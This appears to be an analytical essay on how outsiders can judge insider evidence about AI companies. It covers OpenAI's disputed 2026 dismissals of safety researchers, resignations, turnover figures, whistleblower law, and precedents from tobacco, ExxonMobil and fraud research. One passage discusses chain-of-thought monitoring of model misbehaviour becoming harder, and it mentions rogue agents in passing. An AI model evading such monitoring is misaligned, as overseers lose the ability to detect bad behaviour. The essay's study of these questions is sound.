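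The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies in place at the time and "did his best" to handle the communication with care, which leaves open the possibility that he broke a rule by accident. They were more definite in denying that they were the source for The Information's September 1 article on the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model.

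In their letter, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. That agreement is odd if the rules were already clear. OpenAI could answer that its policies on sensitive information were clear and only its procedures for evaluators needed work, but Korbak's case seems to fall under both.

So both accounts may be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him properly, and managers who found him inconvenient may have enforced it more strictly than usual.

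### Grudges and the claims that can be checked

People who have just lost their jobs have reason to accuse their employer, because they may be angry and need to explain the dismissal to their next employer. OpenAI had as much reason to discredit the researchers. It was already under scrutiny over its rogue agents, and admitting that it had punished safety staff would have done it serious harm.

The accusation and denial alone are weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the researchers would publicly accuse OpenAI with probability 0.9 if it had dismissed them on a pretext, and 0.6 if it had dismissed them fairly. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a pretext. Suppose also that OpenAI would deny retaliating with probability 0.99 if the dismissals were fair, and 0.95 if they were a pretext. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04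 in favor of fair dismissals. Someone who initially put the probability of a pretext at 50% would raise it to 59% after hearing both.

Specific claims are more useful because records exist that could confirm or refute them.

| Claim | What would test it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policies were clear when Korbak dealt with METR | The written policies, with their dates | OpenAI |
| Korbak stayed within his job when he talked to METR | His messages | OpenAI and METR |
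| Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed | The documents he sent and his messages to managers | OpenAI and the recipients |
| Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Email logs, her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive | OpenAI |

Wang's account is the most detailed. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's emails, she says, appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them. She admitted opening a sensitive email and gave several details that OpenAI could easily disprove if they were false, so it would have been foolish to invent them. Still, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and Wang described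 only one email.

OpenAI has most of the records, and it could publish a dated policy without revealing anything about its models. Balesni invited OpenAI to send the three researchers any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that the company would not. But employers seldom discuss the details of a dismissal, partly because former staff may sue, so OpenAI's reluctance to give details is about as likely whether it is right or wrong.

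METR, the only outside body that knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR. It had reason to stay out of the dispute whoever was right, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work and would be in an awkward position if Korbak had given it something he shouldn't have.

Colleagues' responses ought to help, as they did when Anthropic's safety staff confirmed parts of Coxon's account. OpenAI responded to NPR with an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI says the leader sent it to staff on October 7, before the three posted their letter. But the memo isn't independent confirmation, because it is a manager's defense of a management decision and OpenAI chose to release it.

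In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Early in 2026, according to the radio station KFGO, it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". These earlier dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI dismisses safety researchers for objecting, because raising objections is part of their job. Almost any safety researcher it dismisses, for whatever reason, will recently have objected to something. It would be more revealing to know whether OpenAI dismissed people on other teams who had mishandled information in the same way.

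### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They had heard rumours about themselves, including one about a shared "board-level memo", which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

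The three had already left OpenAI, so they knew about the mood there only from others. But the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, so cautious employees will avoid all of them.

If the researchers are right, silence from OpenAI's safety staff will be less reassuring than it used to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the dismissals there was a 0.4 probability that someone on a safety team would warn the public within a year if there was a serious hidden problem, and a 0.05 probability if there wasn't. A year of silence then had a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.95, or 0.63, and lowered the probability of a hidden problem from 50% to 39%. If fear of dismissal cuts those probabilities to 0.1 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.91, and silence lowers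 the probability of a hidden problem only to 48%. A warning would still be strong evidence, but giving one would be riskier and outsiders would hear fewer of them.

Reports from evaluators such as METR could also become less informative, even if their formal access stayed the same, because evaluators learn more when staff talk to them freely. Staff might put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave less for lawyers to find in cases such as California's suit against OpenAI. Documents written before October 2026 would not reflect this caution.

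A later staff letter could roughly test the researchers' fear. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI development. About a quarter of the first signers at all companies stayed anonymous. If OpenAI employees signed a similar letter after the dismissals and a much larger share hid their names, that would support the fear.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

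Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

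OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't answer Robinson, because improving safeguards after each failure is what he described. A better answer would be the usual argument for iterative deployment, that a company can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, though Robinson objects that the failures don't stay small.

His resignation is good evidence that he thought OpenAI's safety work was inadequate and that its launch schedule was partly to blame. He had written the company's accounts of its safety work, so he knew what they were based on. He left by choice and had not been accused of misconduct. He may still have had private grievances or wanted the attention that an essay in a national magazine brings. But readers can judge his argument about iterative deployment without trusting him, because OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

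Unlike Robinson's resignation, the dismissals reveal nothing about the beliefs of the people who left, because OpenAI's managers made the decision. The same was true of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. If outsiders could establish why the managers dismissed the three researchers, they would learn more about the managers' priorities than they can from Robinson's essay, which gives only one employee's judgement of them. But the two sides dispute the reason, so for now Robinson's resignation is more useful evidence.

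The three dismissed researchers and Robinson do not clearly describe the same problem. Robinson's essay appeared two days after news of the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two. The three praised a culture in which, until their dismissal, staff could disagree openly and consult outsiders, while Robinson criticised how the company releases products. They disagree about OpenAI's culture, or at least mean different things by the word, since a company can let its staff argue freely and still launch products too soon.

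### What the two sides still dispute, and what they agree on

On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* still described the disagreement as open. As of December 2026, the public evidence doesn't settle what Korbak and Balesni shared, whether the rules forbade it, or whether Wang's email was the accident she describes. Nor can it settle whether OpenAI would have dismissed three people who did the same things without annoying anyone. Neither Balesni's charge that the company put its own interests first nor OpenAI's denial has therefore been proven.

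The episode shows distrust on both sides. OpenAI's managers said they could no longer trust the three researchers, and Balesni called the managers' stated reasons a pretext. This differs from the distrust of Altman that led to his dismissal in 2023, since the researchers said they hoped OpenAI would keep his September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

The clearest belief here is about the adequacy of current safety work, because the two sides did not disagree about it. Researchers can often detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the industry doesn't yet know how to develop models safely without being able to monitor them, and that this ability is getting worse. They quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had publicly called it "fragile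 and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would make monitoring even harder. The research leader who defended their dismissal wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing. Both OpenAI and outsiders would learn more about its priorities if a more capable model turned out to be harder to monitor and the company had to decide whether to release it. Altman's promise to evaluators will be easier to check. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's access, and METR will know whether OpenAI has limited it.

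## Who leaves, who speaks and who stays silent

OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have made its safety staff more cautious, but even before then the public had heard from only a few of the people who work at AI companies. An employee's opinion becomes public only if that person takes the job, decides to speak, often after leaving, and attracts a reporter's attention. Some opinions are more likely than others to pass each stage, so developers can appear more or less frightened than they are.

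### Who joins and who works on safety

AI developers hire people who were already worried about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leading a team that studied how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. The team was at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, and he then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. If he now calls AI dangerous, he counts as an insider, but he had studied the risks for years before Anthropic hired him.

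The people most alarmed about such AI also seldom apply to work for its developers, because they think nobody should build it. But Anthropic screens recruits for commitment to its mission, so its staff are probably more worried than AI researchers in general.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the research may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek it out. Either way, reporters who mostly quote a company's safety staff will overstate how common that concern is.

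The British research programme RAI UK sorted the concerns that nearly 4,000 AI researchers mentioned. Its *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most were not preoccupied with extinction. The survey Alexander cited found more concern about extinction, but it asked researchers for a probability, and someone can think extinction is possible while worrying mainly about fraud.

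### How many people leave in an ordinary year

The best public figures on turnover come from outside the companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many employees each developer kept. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the firm counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The British company Zeki Data compared hires with departures at ten companies, using public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers, and Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

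| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio isn't a measure of turnover, because a company that is hiring fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. But it can be converted into one. If a company's headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, the share of its staff who leave is

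*d* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff at about 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. Dividing those rates by the 2025 ratios of 4.7 and 21 gives yearly departure rates of about 21% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they are close enough to SignalFire's to suggest that OpenAI loses about a fifth of its staff in an ordinary year and Anthropic about a tenth.

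If SignalFire's departure rate still applied to OpenAI's 4,500 employees, about 800 would leave each year. Well under 1% of that number issue public warnings.

Most of the others probably leave for ordinary reasons unrelated to safety. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

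No public data set appears to separate safety researchers' turnover from that of their colleagues at any of the three companies. The closest thing is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. At SignalFire's rate, a group of 30 would lose about 5 people in one year or 10 in two, so a loss of 14 is far above normal if it happened within a year but only somewhat above normal if it took two. The estimate is also one former employee's count of a small group, many of whom had just lost their team's leaders. There is no similar estimate for Anthropic or DeepMind.

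### What a lone resignation can prove

Suppose that a company has 4,000 employees, and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of quitting with a public warning for personal reasons, such as a grudge or a wish for attention. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^4000 ≈ 0.86

So we should expect such a resignation in most years even if nothing is wrong. The probability of a resignation if something is wrong can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that something was wrong should move to 54% at most.

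The limit falls as a company grows. At the same invented rate, OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in November 2023 would have had a 32% chance of producing at least one such warning in a year, which puts the limit at about 3.1. For Anthropic's 5,300 employees in 2026, the chance is 93% and the limit is 1.08. A lone resignation has therefore become weaker evidence as the companies have grown, yet Jacob Coxon's in 2026 drew far more attention than Jan Leike's in 2024.

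This limit applies only to the bare fact that somebody quit with a warning, not to what that person discloses. Leike's complaint about computing power deserved much more weight than 1.16 because reporters could compare it with a written promise.

Several warnings in one year are much stronger evidence than one. In the example, personal reasons alone would produce an average of two warnings a year. Suppose serious alarm among the staff would raise that average to six. If people decide independently, the probability of at least five warnings is 0.71 with the alarm and 0.05 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 14.

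But people often don't decide to leave independently. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who leave DeepMind to start companies bring "some of their friends with them". When the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from the same project soon followed him. Seven people left OpenAI together to found Anthropic.

Suppose that warnings for personal reasons still average two a year, but come from groups of five friends who all leave at once. The chance of at least one such group in a year is 0.33. If alarm triples the rate, the chance rises to 0.70. Five warnings now have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1, even though the number of reported resignations is the same.

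A warning from a senior person is stronger evidence because there are fewer senior people to produce one by chance. Suppose outsiders decide in advance to watch the 20 people who run a company's safety teams, and that each is ten times as likely as an average employee to quit with a warning for personal reasons. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is still only about 10%, so the likelihood ratio could be as high as 10. This works only if the outsiders choose the group beforehand, because almost anyone who resigns can be described afterwards as important.

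Confirmation from current colleagues also helps, but with 5,300 of them, someone will agree with almost any claim. Evan Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was informative because he led alignment science at Anthropic, so outsiders would have wanted his opinion whether or not he agreed.

Joe Benton's agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, since he was no longer a serving employee. He wrote on September 11, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. Hubinger and Samuel Marks were therefore the two colleagues who backed Coxon while still employed. Benton was also not independent of Hubinger, who had been his manager. He had meant to explain his departure at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him "want to say more now". One warning can therefore prompt another sooner, even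 from someone who had already left for his own reasons.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Far more people may be worried than ever resign or issue a warning. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation who think it is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to object. Hirschman also pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics it most needs.

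Hirschman thought deciding whether to leave was harder when an organisation's actions affect everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to care how its maker performs, but a researcher who leaves Anthropic still has to live with whatever Anthropic builds. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, and who could tell themselves that the worse the policy became, the more the country needed them inside. Someone at an AI company could reason the same way, so even an extremely frightened employee might stay.

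Benton, who left Anthropic, wrote that many of his colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Coxon, who also left, told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe. Both men were explaining why others had not done what they did, so they may have exaggerated their colleagues' helplessness.

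Money is another reason to keep quiet. Employees who quit or are dismissed forfeit their unvested equity, which at these companies can be worth more than many years' salary. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed lose their future payouts. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested equity at risk.

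People who hope to work at an AI company have reason to be careful too. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that junior safety researchers hold back from criticising the leading developers, and says he has heard that some apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one. These are his impressions, and he was arguing for more public pressure on the companies. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. Even if they asked for no changes, an author may write differently when he knows his next employer will read the draft.

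Former employees who speak out can also face abuse. In Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, the head of an AI watchdog group describes a wave of Twitter accounts attacking ex-employees and others who warn about AI as part of a paid influence campaign. He thinks industry insiders are promoting these attacks.

Because of these pressures, staff are likely to under-report distrust of their leaders much more than fear of the technology. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone risks little, because that is close to the company's own position. It is riskier to say that the chief executive is dishonest or puts revenue first, because the chief executive has power over the employee's job.

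### Bengio's advice to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit, addressing "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once dismissed the risks as remote and assumed that others would fix them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the AI race enough. He also rejected the arguments that America must win the race against China and that each company must beat its less scrupulous competitors.

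Bengio's appeal was partly an attempt to recruit these people to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked "time, and people like you". But he had already devoted several years to reducing AI risk, so his need for staff hardly explains his opinion.

The usual reply is that people who leave lose influence. Bengio conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Marks had given a version of the usual reply a month earlier to explain why he stayed at Anthropic.

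The disagreement is largely about whether objecting from inside a company works. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, which supports Bengio's view, but objections from Google's staff helped to end the company's work on Project Maven. Outsiders are also more likely to hear of an internal objection that failed than one that succeeded. If a safety researcher persuades managers to delay a launch by a month, nobody has a reason to resign and the public may never find out.

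Employees who speak up also have more influence when they can credibly threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together. A company can easily replace one departing safety researcher, but it would struggle to replace several hundred of the people who train its models. Bengio's advice might therefore have more effect if many people threatened to follow it together than if they followed it one at a time.

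If many worried employees left a company, later evidence would be harder to interpret. Suppose 1,200 of its 4,000 employees are seriously worried, and half of them leave. The worried share of the staff falls from 30% to about 18% (600 of 3,400). Later surveys and staff letters would make it seem that the staff had become less worried, although nobody had changed their mind.

The exodus would be good evidence that the leavers meant what they said, especially if they gave up a lot of equity. But they would be responding to the same appeal, so outsiders couldn't treat their departures as hundreds of independent judgements. They could speak more freely after leaving, but their knowledge of unreleased models would soon be out of date. Fewer people like Hubinger would also remain inside to confirm or correct the next warning.

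### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws can make speaking out less risky. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Some industries, such as railways, have their own laws, and some states offer further protection.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law protects safety disclosures only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Transformer, the law also defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

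The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 is broader in that it protects people in any industry who report possible breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act separately protects people who work with AI companies, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting concerns. But an employee still has to connect the concern to a breach, the limitation the Right to Warn signers complained of.

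Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would deal with that problem by protecting an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, but in late August it was still a proposal.

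The prospects for AI legislation then got worse. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might not even introduce a joint safety bill before the November election. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither report concerns Grassley's bill directly.

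Even his bill would help much more with some complaints than with others. An engineer who thinks a model could help cause an epidemic could point to a specific danger, but one who thinks the chief executive misleads the board, or cares more about revenue than safety, might not be able to. So public evidence about leaders' honesty and priorities would probably remain scarce.

Companies also have internal channels for raising concerns. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, but Transformer notes that reports go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish such policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It found that many didn't know, understand or trust the internal systems.

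If speaking became safer, outsiders would hear more warnings, including more mistaken ones, and each would be a weaker sign of conviction because the speaker had risked less. Silence would become more informative, though, because fear would be a less likely reason for it.

### Whom the press reports

Reporters mostly hear from people who have already tried internal channels without success. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that nearly all of them had raised their concerns informally, and then through an official channel, before they approached the press. This makes companies look worse at handling objections than they are, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem has no reason to go to the press.

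Editors also prefer a frightening warning to a dull one. A researcher who leaves because the work has become tedious, or who stays because the safety work is going fairly well, isn't news. Press coverage therefore tends to exaggerate both fear and discontent, while the pressures on staff lead them to hide both. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out, particularly for distrust of leaders, which staff have the strongest reasons to hide.

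### Asking staff anonymously

An anonymous survey of everyone at an AI developer would avoid most of these filters, because it would also reach people who haven't left, spoken out or met a reporter. There seem to be no published results from such a survey.

The nearest evidence is a poll by Movchan Agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers polled had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. This supports the idea that many worried people stay silent, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82% could include someone who said nothing about a chatbot's wrong answers. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of OpenAI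 and Anthropic.

The poll also found that 72% of respondents would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. At Anthropic, only about a tenth of the staff signed the July statement on its first day, and the statement didn't ask for a pause. People may be bolder in an anonymous poll, or the workers polled may have been quite unlike Anthropic's.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. Its questions cover what concerns staff know of, what stops them speaking up and how their employers handle reports. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and the organisers say they don't record IP addresses. To keep out impostors, they include questions about trivial details that only employees would probably know.

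AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one yet. The survey is about reporting concerns, so its results may reveal little about how dangerous staff think AI is. AIWI also doesn't intend to compare companies. Employees with something to complain about are more likely to spend fifteen minutes on the survey.

The response rate will matter as much as the answers. If 30% of a company's staff replied and 60% of them said they were seriously worried, the true share of all staff who were worried could be anywhere from 18%, if none of those who didn't reply were worried, to 88%, if all of them were.

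## How insider evidence has held up in other industries

Even a perfect survey of AI staff would show only what they believe, and nobody can check most of their predictions yet. In some older industries, scientists and courts have established much of the truth. Those cases can help outsiders judge how well a company's private papers reflect what its people believed, and how often employees who accuse their employer are right.

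Tobacco is the best-known case. In 1994 the heads of seven American cigarette companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Leaks and lawsuits then made public millions of pages of the companies' internal documents. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the effects of smoking. The memo is strong evidence of what the lawyer believed, because he gained nothing by telling colleagues this. It is weaker evidence of what the executives who testified 31 years later believed, though they almost certainly knew about the research.

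### ExxonMobil's papers and its advertisements

The most careful measurement of a gap between private and public statements concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed by merging in 1999. The public documents included advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles, in *The New York Times*. The authors worked as follows:

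1. They read each document's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and the rest where necessary, and marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people.
2. They excused doubts that were reasonable at the time. Until 1990 a document could doubt that warming was happening, and until 1995 that people were causing it, because the United Nations' climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years.
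3. They gave each document an overall position.
4. One author coded everything. To test the coding, both authors independently coded a random 36 documents, and they agreed on 89% of the overall positions.

| | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
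| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Twenty-one of the 26 advertorials that took a position expressed only doubt. Nine of these appeared in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto agreement to limit emissions.

The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the second step, excusing early doubts. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal papers would have counted as acknowledging human-caused warming outright, while 11 would have counted as mixed and 4 as doubtful. A 1982 Exxon briefing is typical. It contained a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also a statement that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming so far. Exxon's scientists thought warming was likely but not certain and were honest about the gaps in the evidence, whereas the advertorials mostly mentioned only the gaps.

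Another weakness is that all but two of the internal papers were written before the climate panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. A change of mind at the company is unlikely to explain the difference between them, because its scientists were still acknowledging human-caused warming in journals during the years when the advertorials cast doubt on it.

The company published its science openly in journals for specialists but told newspaper readers something different. A similar comparison for an AI developer would need to separate the technical reports that few people read from the interviews and advertisements that reach millions.

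### The company's objections

ExxonMobil first pointed to a few sentences in two advertorials that it thought undercut the analysis, but Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that their study had included both. In 2020 the journal that had published the study printed a longer critique by Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises his objections:

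- Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and the authors had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's private papers.
- The authors had examined only a tiny share of the advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace.
- A review that ExxonMobil had commissioned questioned the authors' method.

Swarup's most serious objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. If Mobil had cast doubt on a danger that only Exxon had studied, the comparison would not show that either company misled people about what it knew. Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* by citing a 1983 Mobil report. Its writers noted considerable scientific uncertainty but also warned that the seas could rise 15 to 20 feet if some estimates were correct. The merged company also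 kept running sceptical advertorials after 1999. This evidence largely answers the objection, although Supran and Oreskes had far fewer private papers from Mobil than from Exxon.

The objection about the sample made less difference. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) searched 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt and 8 (21%) acknowledged human-caused warming. The gap is a little smaller than in the original study but still large.

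Kimberly Neuendorf acknowledged in the review Swarup cited that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* reports her criticisms that the coders were not impartial and that the study had no data on how the public understood the advertorials. She was right about the missing data, so the study can show that the advertorials were misleading but not how many readers they misled. On impartiality, both sides had interests, since the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for the original study, whose authors have long criticised the oil industry. But the documents are available for anyone to recode, and according to the authors, Swarup did not challenge their findings about any of the 187.

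### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on fraud is more useful for judging individual employees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studies 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers drew these cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought between 1996 and 2004, leaving out weak ones, such as suits that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. The frauds are "alleged" because companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting anything. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it.

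"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. A company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of them. Employees exposed 26 of the remaining 152 (17%), more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 10. Employees may have exposed more than 26, because some of the journalists and analysts who received the credit could have had a secret tip from an insider.

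The person newspapers call the whistleblower is sometimes not the one who exposed the fraud. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud because its reporting came first. Insiders who speak after a scandal has begun can still add important details, but they risk less and their accounts are less independent of what others are saying.

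Employees who exposed fraud usually suffered for it. In 10 of the 27 employee cases studied more closely, the people involved hid their names. In 82% of the other 17, the employee alleged that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own accounts, but the consequences of speaking may be even worse than they suggest, because people who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet.

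The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new whistleblower protection, but a study of corporate fraud found no evidence that it brought more of them forward. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds before the law and 5 of 38 after it. Thirty-eight cases are too few to prove that the law failed, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from similar protection for AI staff.

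### Grudges and rewards

Companies often answer an accusation by questioning the accuser's motives. Some of the whistleblowers in this study did have bad motives, and the study lists revenge as a possible one for three of those who gave their names. One of the three, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried unsuccessfully to bet against its shares, get money from a short seller and sell his story to a newspaper. Yet all three cases were strong enough to pass the study's filters, which suggests that people acting out of resentment or greed can still report a real fraud.

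Of the cases with a named employee, 29% also involved a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had dismissed these employees for objecting internally or the employees had made their accusations in revenge for being dismissed. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

The evidence about money is better. Under the False Claims Act, an American who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Two cases in the sample paid $35 million each, and a third paid $70 million. These rewards are much more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41%) in healthcare, compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries.

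If rewards also encouraged false accusations, a larger share of lawsuits should have been weak in healthcare than elsewhere, but the share was smaller. The paper classed 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43%) as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. (A draft prints 36.7% for healthcare, which doesn't match its own counts.) With only 30 healthcare suits, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The test is also indirect, because shareholders brought these suits, not the employees who stood to win rewards. The result doesn't support the idea that rewarded insiders are less accurate, but it can't rule it out. The possibility of a reward is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the complaint that OpenAI employees made to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024.

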